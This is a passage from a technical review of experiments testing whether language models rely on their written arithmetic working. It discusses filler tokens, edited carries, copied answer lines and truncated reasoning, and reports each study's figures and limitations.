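| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Qwen3.5-397B hardly needs help with problems as large as those that Zhu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model could not solve when it answered directly. For the models that filler did help, Baherwani and colleagues report that it added much less than explicit written reasoning on the same problems. The content of the written steps therefore probably matters, but filler tests don't cleanly measure how much.

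Filler can change accuracy without helping the model calculate. When Qwen3-235B multiplied with no examples in its prompt, some filler still helped after Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. The model could not have worked on the particular problem at those tokens, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in where the model directed its attention. Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication almost to zero because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers.

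### Intermediate values behind the dots

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model calculates during filler, such as dots or counting, but its activations can help. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Fifty counting tokens raised Kimi's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, while 50 dots raised DeepSeek's only from 21.1% to 24.1%. On small systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%.

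To find out what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the addition task, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not. An automatic version of the method, in which another language model interpreted the most prominent tokens, recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases across the four kinds of task.

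A value that researchers can read from the activations might still play no part in the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored activations at the filler tokens with those from a similar question that had a different intermediate value. Across 409 pairs of equation problems, the swap changed the answer 34.7% of the time, but it produced the other question's answer only 6.4% of the time. The activations at the filler tokens therefore affect the answer but rarely determine it on their own.

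Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With filler dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more tokens. This suggests that filler gives the model more tokens for the internal calculation it uses to answer immediately, while written steps lead it through a different calculation, one value at a time. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and relies on the general pattern in charts of 500 problems per condition.

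## Changing one written digit or carry and letting the model continue

If a model uses its written working to reach the answer, then cutting the text off right after a false carry and letting the model continue should lead to one particular wrong answer. Researchers have tested this on long multiplication, addition and word problems.

### A changed carry in long multiplication

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained to multiply with written digits and carries. Without written working, the model fails completely on four-digit by four-digit problems, so it has no total of its own to fall back on. The test went as follows:

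1. The model wrote its full working for a four-digit by four-digit problem that was not in its training data.
2. The researchers replaced one number in the working with a random number of the same length. If the number had two or more digits, they kept its first digit to avoid extreme values.
3. They deleted everything after the replaced number.
4. The model wrote the rest of the working and the answer.
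5. The researchers calculated what correct arithmetic would give from the wrong number onwards, and counted the edit as a success only if the model's output matched.

In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, starting with the units. The line for 3 × 7 contained the product 21, the digit 1 and the carry 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4. The next step is 9 × 7 = 63. Adding the false carry gives 67 instead of 65, so the model should write 7 instead of 5. Both totals pass on a carry of 6, so the remaining digits stay the same. The result should therefore change from 59451 to 59471, and the model did write 59471.

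The model could have recovered the true carry from the 21, which was still on the line just before the false carry, or from the 3 and the 7. Instead, it followed the written route on this step and used the 4, which was in the place where the layout puts carries.

The researchers made 9,999 such edits:

| Outcome | Edits | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,383 | Gave the answer that follows from the wrong number |
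| Shortcut error | 1,291 | Skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication, usually by 0 or 1 |
| Addition error | 767 | Added up the partial products wrongly |
| Reconstruction error | 496 | Gave a partial product that conflicts with the digits it had written |
| Copy error | 6 | Miscopied a partial product into the addition |
| Other | 56 | |

The success rate is 73.8%, which luck can't explain because the answers have seven or eight digits. The rate covers edits to carries, result digits, numbers in the final addition, and the stated final result, which the model only has to copy. Shortcut and reconstruction errors can come only from edits to digits and carries, because the model has finished multiplying by the time it adds the partial products. The success rate for those edits is therefore probably below 73.8%.

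Shortcut errors make up almost half of the failures. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The model correctly included the 9 when it wrote the next digit, but then gave the result as 7967000, as if nothing had changed. If the altered carry came from the units column, carrying it through correctly would have given 8057000, because 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries through the 9 to the 7.

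Zhu and colleagues explain that when the model multiplies a number by 1, it seems to copy that number directly instead of collecting the digits it has just written. Its training gave it no reason to do otherwise, because in a correct working, multiplying by 1 never produces a carry and always gives the original number. Multiplying by 0 is just as predictable. About 18% of the digits in random four-digit numbers are 0 or 1, so a model that took the shortcut at those digits and used its written working everywhere else could easily make shortcut errors in 12.9% of edits, the rate in this experiment.

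Reconstruction errors may have a similar cause. The model might sometimes calculate a partial product such as 8493 × 7 internally and write the true value beneath digits that imply a different one. But ordinary slips would also be counted as reconstruction errors. Slips are a less likely cause of the addition errors, which followed 7.7% of edits, because the model was almost always right when its working was left unedited. Where the researchers edited a number in the final addition, the true partial product still appeared a few lines above, and the model may have mixed digits from the true and edited numbers.

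A written carry is easier to manipulate than a carry inside a model. When Dalton swapped carry information in a different model's activations, that model's answers to addition problems did not reliably change as predicted.

### Answer digits that also record the carry

Lee and colleagues altered answers instead of scratchpads. They used their small models that wrote only the total of a three-digit sum, in either normal or reversed order. Each model received the question and the first two digits of the answer, including a mistake, and wrote the third digit. The researchers scored this digit against the true sum, so a high score means the model recovered from the mistake.

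The experiment tested two kinds of mistake. A random change replaced the first two digits with random ones. A small change raised or lowered only the second digit by 1. The experiment measured how often the third digit was exactly right and how often it was within 1 of the right digit, treating 9 and 0 as neighbours.

| Order of the answer | Mistake | Third digit exactly right | Third digit within 1 |
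|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Random | 81.26% | 100% |
| Reversed | Small | 90.47% | 100% |
| Normal | Random | 49.88% | 61.55% |
| Normal | Small | 99.85% | 100% |

The column rule explains why the reversed order never goes wrong by more than 1. A model that writes the units first can recover each carry from the latest result digit and the two digits above it, and then calculate the next result digit:

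```
cᵢ   = (yᵢ − aᵢ − bᵢ) mod 10
cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋
yᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ₊₁ + bᵢ₊₁ + cᵢ₊₁) mod 10
```

The digits aᵢ₊₁ and bᵢ₊₁ come from the question, which the researchers did not change, so the altered answer can affect the next digit only through the carry, which is 0 or 1. If a false digit makes the model use the wrong carry, its next digit is off by exactly 1.

A false digit should affect the carry only in a column whose digits add up to 9, such as the tens column of 467 + 335, where the correct result digit is 0. If someone changes the 0 to a 9, the formula gives an incoming carry of 0, so nothing carries into the hundreds column and the hundreds digit becomes 7 instead of 8. Changing the 0 to a 4 gives an incoming carry of 5, which is impossible, so the rule doesn't determine what the model should write next.

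A model that used the written digit only in such columns would get the third digit wrong at most about 10% of the time. Small changes produced errors in 9.53% of cases, consistent with this limit, but random changes produced errors in 18.74%. Some of the false digits must therefore have changed a carry that the question already determined. The model may have learned a cruder rule, such as carrying whenever the result digit is smaller than the digit above it. That rule nearly always works in a correct sum, and changing the digit by 1 would rarely make it give the wrong carry, but a random false digit often would.

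In the normal order, the third digit is the units digit, which is the last digit of a₀ + b₀ and needs no carry, so the hundreds and tens should not affect it. Yet after random changes the model got it right only about half the time, which neither the written route nor the internal route predicts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's output depends on the preceding digits in complicated ways. The model had also never seen a sum in training whose first two digits were badly wrong, and a model can behave oddly on text unlike its training data. So a false number can make an answer wrong even if the model calculates nothing from it.

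In written multiplication, too, each result digit shows which carry came into its column, because that carry is never more than 8. Zhu and colleagues cut the text immediately after the number they changed, which removed the later digits that would have shown the true carry.

### Training a model to correct an inserted error

Zhu and colleagues' model was trained only on correct working. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct errors in their own working. They used three open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which again multiplied two four-digit numbers, this time by writing the partial products and adding them one at a time.

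Four fifths of the training examples were correct. The rest each contained one to four false steps. Each false step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers trained the model to write the admission and the correction but not the false step.

Half of the errors inserted into additions were carry errors of the kind Bie and colleagues found in large commercial models. For example, in 9872 + 86380, the leftmost column should come to 9 (8 plus a carry of 1). The false step treats it as 10, so the total becomes 106252 instead of 96252.

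The researchers cut each working immediately after its first false step and let the model continue. They checked whether its next step was the admission and whether the step after that was correct. Some of the errors came from the program that had inserted the training errors. Others were natural errors, made by a copy of the model trained only on correct working.

The model built on Qwen2.5-Math flagged all of the inserted errors and corrected 99% of them. With natural errors, it flagged 78% and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it wrote the same wrong number again. The model built on Gemma 3 flagged 83% of inserted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones. Models trained only on correct working could not correct either kind of error.

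Unfamiliar errors do not explain the drop, because the program reproduced 95.3% of Qwen's exact wrong steps at least once when the researchers ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 natural errors. The two kinds of error differ in where they occur. The program puts errors into steps chosen at random, most of which the model can do easily. Natural errors occur in steps that the model gets wrong when it calculates for itself, and to correct them it has to repeat the same calculation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have separate circuits for calculating a step and for checking it, and may not have learned to use the result of the check to change the calculation.

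A model that corrects an error here redoes one step using the numbers already written. To replace 106252 with 96252, it only has to add 9872 and 86380 again.

### Recovery in word problems

Before these multiplication experiments, researchers altered numbers in school word problems, and models recovered much more often. Tan (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested three commercial models. In one case, PaLM Bison did not recover. The problem described a bush with 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones, and the model wrote that the clusters held 6 × 20 = 120 raspberries. Tan changed 120 to 206, deleted everything after that sentence, and let the model continue. It added 67 to 206 and answered 273 instead of the correct 187.

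Tan did this with up to ten false values for each intermediate number in 27 problems that all three models had solved with fully correct working. In a second condition, Tan changed a number in the question instead and had the model solve the new problem from the start. The table also shows each model's accuracy on the whole problem set when the prompt did not ask for steps.

| Model | Accuracy when not asked for steps | Predicted answer after a change in the question | Predicted answer after a change in the working |
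|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.8% | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| Cohere Command | 6.1% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 17.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% |

Changing the question provides a useful baseline, since a model has to recalculate everything and can fail only by making a mistake. Command and Bison gave the predicted answer equally often whether the question or the working was changed, so their failures with altered working may be ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5 handled altered questions best but did far worse with altered working. It often ignored the false number, and sometimes it wrote that there had been a mistake and corrected it. It could also solve the most problems without being asked for steps, although it often wrote steps anyway.

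Yee and colleagues tested what makes a model recover by altering numbers in the working of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of word problems. Adding 101 to a number led all three models to recover more often than adding 1. GPT-4 was also more likely to point out the larger errors, while the other two mostly recovered without mentioning them. Changing ten random letters in the text before the error also raised the recovery rate, presumably because text with visible typos is more likely to contain other mistakes.

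The researchers also varied how much evidence for the true value remained on the page, testing only GPT-4. The model recovered most often when the altered number had already appeared correctly in the question or an earlier step, where the model could look it up. It recovered less often when the altered number was the first result of a calculation, and least often when the researchers also changed that result's next appearance to match.

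These findings suggest that carry errors are hard to catch. A false carry in addition is always off by exactly 1. If the carry appears twice in the layout, changing both copies produces the consistent kind of error that GPT-4 corrected least.

More recent models recover better. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, from small ones with 3 or 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.2. They had each model continue either the start of a correct solution to a word problem or the same start with one false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. With the false equation, the small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy, and large models lost much less. When the researchers kept the true equation and added a sentence attributing a false one to the problem's author, the small models lost only about 10%. This second test changed more than the arithmetic because it also named an author,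 but the smaller loss fits Yee and colleagues' finding that models recover better when the true value is still in the text.

### Easy questions and easy steps

Word problems may be easier than long multiplication for the models to solve without written working. In line with this, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that models' reasoning was less faithful on easier versions of addition tasks, and that larger models were often less faithful than smaller ones.

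Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the idea on a larger scale, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They counted the error as propagated if the final answer was wrong. They counted a right answer as a self-correction if the model pointed out the error and as a silent bypass if it did not.

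On school word problems, where Gemma's accuracy was 86.5%, 94.5% of the continuations were silent bypasses and only 3.9% propagated the error. When the researchers made the same kind of change to numbers in a harder task, evaluating long arithmetic expressions, 64.5% of the errors propagated. On a multiple-choice exam benchmark that used the same format and edits for every subject, propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, and tended to be higher in harder subjects. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same overall pattern.

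Jia and Mu's measure is looser than a test on columns, though, because any wrong answer can count as propagation, even one that doesn't follow from the false step. A false step may also cause errors in other ways, as in Lee and colleagues' normal-order sums, and this is more likely on a hard question. Jia and Mu measured difficulty by accuracy with written working, which is weak evidence of what the model could do without it.

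The kind of edit also matters more than their overall analysis suggests. They attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. But on the arithmetic expressions, 64.5% of errors propagated when they altered a number, compared with 18.6% to 24.2% when they altered the wording of a step. The 64.5% figure is the relevant one for written arithmetic, where nearly everything on the page is a number.

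A silent bypass on a word problem may also mean that Gemma repaired the false step, rather than that it had the answer from the start. In Tan's tests, GPT-3.5 solved fewer than half of such problems when the prompt did not ask for steps, so the smaller Gemma seems unlikely to have had nearly all the answers from the start. If Gemma did repair the step, the ease of that step mattered more than the ease of the whole question.

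But how easy a step is to repair can't alone explain why the false carries in long multiplication propagated. The model that Zhu and colleagues tested used the false carry of 4 even though few steps are easier to repair than 3 × 7 = 21. That model differs from the ones that recovered in word problems in at least two other ways. It is small, and small models followed false equations most in Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests. It had also trained on tens of thousands of correct workings in a single layout, and models that Wu and colleagues trained only on correct working did not correct errors either. Comparing multiplication with word problems can't separate the effects of these differences.

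Zhu and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, because every edit involved the same model, layout and training. The model usually followed the false number. Exceptions were most common when it was multiplying by 0 or 1, where it could get the partial product without the written digits. Within this one model, then, it mattered whether the model had an easier way to get the next number it needed, and how easily it could have checked the false number seems to have mattered much less.

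## Complete workings with a wrong result, and answers copied from the page

In the tests of altered carries, the model had to write the remaining columns itself. When it is given a finished working, it can copy the total instead. If the working contains a mistake, copying may give the same wrong total as calculating from the written steps, so the total alone may not show which the model did.

### One model at three stages of training

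Dalton ran the closest study of carries that a model writes in its own way, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released copies of the model from several points in its training, and Dalton compared three of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, has a section on each of the stages that produced them:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses.
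- In preference training, by a method called DPO, the model sees pairs of responses and learns to make the better one more likely.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and the training rewards those whose answers a program can confirm.

Dalton calls the copies SFT, DPO and Full. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers of the SFT copy first trained it on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, then on about 2.2 million more examples with the reasoning removed.

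The main set has 384 sums, 128 each with two, four and six digits. Some have no carries, some have a carry that runs through every column, and some have digits that suggest a long chain of carries where there is none. Dalton asked each question twice, once for only the answer and once for a step-by-step solution. The prompt did not specify a layout, but the models mostly worked column by column, writing lines such as "Write down 0, carry over 1".

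Dalton dropped responses that were still unfinished after 2,048 tokens. Full often kept writing without reaching an answer. It finished both of its responses on only 63 of the 128 six-digit sums, while SFT finished both on 127. Full's accuracy on long sums therefore covers only the ones it finished.

### Replaying a finished working

Dalton's replay test used 100 sums, 64 with two digits and 36 with four. SFT and Full each wrote a working for every sum. Dalton then gave each working to both models by teacher forcing, stopping just before the final answer, and had them generate the total. The table shows how many of the 100 totals were right.

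| Model that answers | No working | SFT's working | Full's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99 | 89 | 96 |
| Full | 98 | 91 | 95 |

Both models did best with no working. When they were given one, its quality mattered much more than which model read it. SFT's workings had originally led to the right answer on 90 sums and Full's on 97, and both models scored within two points of those figures when reading them. Replacing SFT's workings with Full's raised SFT's accuracy by 7 points and Full's by 4, and Dalton could not distinguish the difference between these gains from chance.

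The high scores without working may partly reflect memory. Dalton searched Olmo's public post-training data for the sums in the main set and found 76 of the 98 distinct two-digit sums but only one of the 98 distinct four-digit sums.

On ten of the 100 sums, SFT's working led to a wrong answer, although SFT and Full both got the sum right without any working. When Dalton replayed these ten workings, SFT repeated the wrong answer every time. Full repeated it on seven and gave the right total on three.

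Both models could answer the question, which was still in the input, but the text on the page usually changed their answer. The internal route alone cannot explain this. Shared causes do not explain it well either, because a mistake in a model's direct calculation would also have appeared when it answered without working.

The result does not show that either model recalculated the total from the carries. Suppose a working for 467 + 335 loses the carry from the units, so that its lines read "write 2", "write 9" and "write 7". A model could reach 792 either by copying the written digits or by redoing the sum with the false carry. Distinguishing the two would require a working whose carries give one total and whose written digits give another, and the replay test included none.

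Full's three recoveries are hard to interpret. Full may be more likely to check a working, or it may rely less on a working that another model wrote, since all ten workings came from SFT. Three recoveries out of ten could also easily be chance.

### The line that states the answer

Copying is easier to isolate in word problems, because their workings often end with a separate line, such as "The answer is 24", that an experimenter can change or delete without altering the steps. Garcia did this with school word problems from GSM8K, a standard test set.

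Garcia began with the kind of test that many studies of written reasoning use. He altered one third of a correct working at a time by swapping plus and minus signs and adding 1 to numbers, left the rest of the text in place, and asked for the answer. When he altered the last third, the change could also turn "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". He then repeated the test on workings without the answer line. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters:

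| Part of the working altered | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

With the answer line included, altering the last third lowered the score by 76 points. Without that line, the same kind of alteration lowered it by 4 points. Most of the original drop came from the model repeating a number that Garcia had altered, so it doesn't show that the model does its important calculation in the last third.

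The model got only 6% of these problems right from the question alone, so it needed something on the page. The high accuracy in the other rows therefore does not show that the steps had no effect on the answer. When Garcia altered the first third of the working, the later lines still contained the correct results, just as changing a carry in a finished column working leaves the digits below it unchanged.

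The 19-fold figure applies only to Qwen 2.5-3B. Removing the answer line also cut the effect of late alterations in Qwen 2.5-14B, from 17 points to 2. The comparison is harder to interpret for Qwen 2.5-7B, because its accuracy on unaltered workings fell from 61% to 27% when a neutral sentence replaced the answer line. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats, where the drop shrank from 97.4 points to 10.5. The wording of the replacement sentence also affected the answers. After "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", the 7B model put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 problems.

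Garcia also combined correct and wrong steps with correct and wrong answer lines. The two models here are Qwen 2.5-3B and the newer Qwen3-8B:

| Steps | Answer line | 3B: right | 3B: repeats the wrong answer | 8B: right | 8B: repeats the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | | 100% | |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | | 98.7% | |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 56% | 35.3% | 64.7% |
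| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 95% | 4.7% | 92.0% |

When the answer line was correct, wrong steps barely lowered accuracy, as the copying route predicts. But the steps had some effect when the line was wrong, where the 3B model was right 40% of the time with correct steps and 2% with wrong ones. Garcia calls the answer text dominant, which fits these figures, but a model that only copied would have scored the same in the last two rows.

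The position of the false answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it on 2% of problems when Garcia put it in a header before the question, and on 59% when it came at the end of the working. Qwen 2.5-3B copied false answers even when it had written the steps itself. It wrote correct workings for 147 problems, and when Garcia changed only the answer lines, it repeated the false answer 69% of the time.

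### Larger models copy less

Garcia ran the test with correct steps and a false answer line on ten models:

| Model | Parameters | Repeats the false answer | Gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 billion | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 billion | 47% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 8 billion | 59% or 100% | 41% or 0% |
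| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 15 billion | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 33 billion | 1% | 94% |

Qwen 2.5-7B has two results because Garcia used two versions of the false answer line. The more forceful version misled the model every time and also led to the stray minus signs. If a false answer with the wrong sign does not count as a repetition, the repetition rate falls from 100% to 30%, but the model still never gave the right answer.

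The size effect is clearest within the Qwen 2.5 family. With the same version of the false line, the rate of repeating the false answer fell from 59% at 7B to 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The effect is much less regular across families. The rate ranged from 6% to 48% among the three models with about 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B repeated the false answer about as often as the much smaller Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini is hard to compare with the others because it was right on only 33% of problems even when the answer line was correct.

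Garcia describes near-total copying at 7B across three families, but the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model with further training on reasoning text from a larger system, so the evidence covers only two families. He tested only one model at 32B and none larger, so the results give little evidence about the largest commercial models.

Already knowing the answers only partly explains how Qwen 2.5-32B resisted the false line. It could solve 30 of the 100 problems from the question alone. On the other 70, it still gave the right answer 93% of the time and repeated the false one only once. It must have got those right answers from the correct steps, either by finishing the calculation or by finding the result in an earlier line.

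General instruction training does not seem to cause the copying. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the false answer on 90% of problems without that training and on 59% with it.

### A number has to look like an answer

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested whether copying hides a calculation the model could otherwise do. He used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and word problems each model had already solved. In one condition, he kept the correct steps but replaced the final result with a wrong number. In another, he cut the working off before the final result first appeared. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer.

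| What stands before the answer | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps and a wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut before the final result | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

The models recovered some correct answers when the wrong number was deleted, so they could do part of the remaining calculation when they had nothing to copy. For Qwen, the rise from 10.6% to 39.9% shows that the written steps helped. But the models were still wrong most of the time, and about three quarters of the recovered answers needed only one more operation.

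When the models wrote freely, their answers matched the last number in their working 96% to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time even when the answers were wrong. Liu treats this as further evidence of copying, but it is weak evidence because a model that calculates its answer step by step will also usually end its working with the result, right or wrong. The altered workings are much more informative.

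Copying also depends on how the text presents the number. Liu added a wrong number after a working that ended in the right answer. When "the answer is" came before the wrong number, Qwen copied it 89% of the time and Llama 88%. When the number stood alone, the rates were 45% and 26%, and when it followed the word "Note", they were 21% and 34%.

This matters for column arithmetic because the last number in a column working is often a carry. In "write 8 and carry 0", the 0 is not presented as the answer, and copying it would not give a plausible total. A small model is most likely to copy a total on a line of its own. Gathering 8, 0 and 2 from three separate lines also requires selecting the right digit from each, which neither Liu nor Garcia tested.

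Liu found much less copying in larger models than Garcia did. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the added wrong number as its answer only 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on which number was added. Liu kept the correct answer line and added the wrong number after it, whereas Garcia replaced the answer line. A model shown two answers may be more likely to give the one that agrees with the steps. The size at which copying becomes less common therefore depends on the test as well as on the model.

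### Three controls, applied to columns

Garcia proposes three checks for any study that alters written steps:

1. Measure question-only accuracy, and show that the model does significantly better with the working.
2. Record where the working states the answer, because an alteration there may only change what the model copies.
3. Alter the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three.

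He also recommends repeating the test with the answer line removed. The checks matter most for tests that leave the text after the altered number in place. In the tests by Tan, by Yee and colleagues, and by Jia and Mu, the model wrote that text itself, so it had no later result to copy.

Dalton's replay test meets the controls only in part. It measures question-only accuracy with the same models on the same sums, but the models did worse with the working than without it, so the first condition fails. This would invalidate a conclusion based on right answers surviving a false working, but it matters much less for the ten wrong workings, where the models abandoned answers they could give unaided. On the second control, Dalton stopped the text before the final answer, but the digit for each column was already on the page. The third does not apply well, because the test swapped whole workings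 rather than altering particular places in them.

Of the sums it finished on the main set, which includes six-digit sums, Full got 93.1% right when it wrote out steps and 86.9% right when it did not. Full was the only one of the three copies with a statistically significant gain, so Full on longer sums is a better subject for the first control than either model in the replay test.

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Wu, Kapur and colleagues, the model also has nothing later on the page to copy, but Lee and colleagues altered only one position, the start of the total.

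Of the column studies, the multiplication experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to meeting all three controls. Accuracy with and without working differed greatly, but the direct answers came from a separately trained copy, not from the model whose working the researchers altered.

They also left no later result on the page. But one of the four kinds of edit changed the stated final result, which the model only had to repeat, although the correct total was still on the line above. Their overall success rate of 73.8% therefore mixes copying with calculation.

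If the four kinds of edit were equally common and the model copied every false final result, about 2,500 of the 7,383 successes were copies. By this rough estimate, the model succeeded in about 4,900 (65%) of the other 7,500 edits, where it had to calculate from the false number to reach the predicted answer.

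## Cutting the working short or hiding part of it

Changing a number in the working shows whether a model follows a false step, but it doesn't show whether the model needed the correct one. To test that, researchers cut the working short or hide part of it. They either stop the model partway and ask for an answer, or leave the text in place and block the model from reading chosen lines. Neither method introduces a false step, so any new errors come from the missing working or from the interruption itself.

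### Answering early

Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of the first test on a 175-billion-parameter model. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they sampled 100 workings, which averaged four sentences. They cut each working after every sentence, asked for the answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the complete working. They reasoned that if further sentences no longer changed the answer, the model was writing post hoc, meaning after the conclusion was already certain.

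The working changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. To compare the sets, they measured the area between the curve of matching answers and the 100% line. An area of 0 means that cutting the working never changed the answer. They calculated the same area for a second test, in which another model wrote a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. These are four of the eight sets:

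| Questions | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working | Area, working cut short | Area, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic exam questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The two tests rank the sets in almost the same order, but that order is only weakly related to how much the working helped. On the logic questions, the working changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its working without getting better answers from it.

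Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the working helped for reasons other than its content. They had a language model that could not see the question reword the start of each working. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact phrasing probably did not carry hidden information. Replacing the working with dots gave no improvement over answering without working, although some later models do improve with filler.

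### Equal answers with and without working

To compare models of many sizes with less computation, Lanham and colleagues cut the working at only one point, before its first sentence. They counted how often each model gave the same answer as it did after the full working, and took matching answers as a sign that the model had not needed the working. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion.

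They then tested addition, where they could control the difficulty, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with two or three digits each. In the examples they print, the largest model regrouped 264 + 964 as 264 + 900 + 64 and added eight numbers in pairs, rather than writing columns. Answers with and without working matched more often as the models grew and, for models of the same size, as the sums got easier. They concluded that anyone who wants working that explains the answer may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

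Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with openly available models. They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 2,000 sums for each combination of digit length and number of terms. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most on both two-digit and three-digit sums. Making the sums harder did not change which size of model relied most on its working, though three sizes are too few to settle this.

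Bentham and colleagues mainly object to the measure, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without its working. On multiple-choice questions, weak models often picked the same letter whatever the options were, so their answers matched for a trivial reason. Once the researchers corrected for this habit, the rate of matching answers closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, so accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the variation). They doubt that a model's working becomes less faithful just because the model gets more questions right.

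For sums, part of the link with accuracy is simple counting. Two right totals for the same sum are the same total. If a model is right on a share acc of sums with working and acc∅ without, then

```
share of equal answers ≥ acc + acc∅ − 1
```

In Dalton's replay test, Full got 95 of 100 sums right after reading its own working and 98 right with none, so its answers must have matched on at least 93. These matches don't show that Full hardly needed its working, because a correct working leads to the same answer whether Full follows it or computes the sum internally. When Full read ten false workings, it gave wrong answers to seven sums that it could get right unaided.

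### The fall after the working begins

Dalton also cut off each working from the replay test after two thirds of its tokens, added the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. SFT and Full were each given workings by both models, and in all four combinations they got between 17 and 22 of the 100 sums right. They had got 99 and 98 right with no working, and between 89 and 96 with the complete working.

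The damage had begun by the end of the first third of the working, where Dalton measured only the probability that the model assigned to the right total. When SFT read its own workings, this probability, averaged on a log scale, was 86% before any working, 2.5% after one third, 0.1% after two thirds and 31% at the end. The last figure is far below the 89% accuracy because a few very low probabilities sharply lower an average on a log scale.

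A second experiment tracked how the answer changed over the course of the working. It used 45 four-digit and 32 six-digit sums for which SFT, DPO and Full had all written a usable working. Dalton cut off each working after each heading, sentence or separate step in turn and asked all three models for the total at each point. For workings that had originally ended in the right answer, many answers were right before the working began, but accuracy dropped sharply after the first few steps and rose again near the end. This pattern held for both lengths of sum, whichever model had written the working and whichever model was given it.

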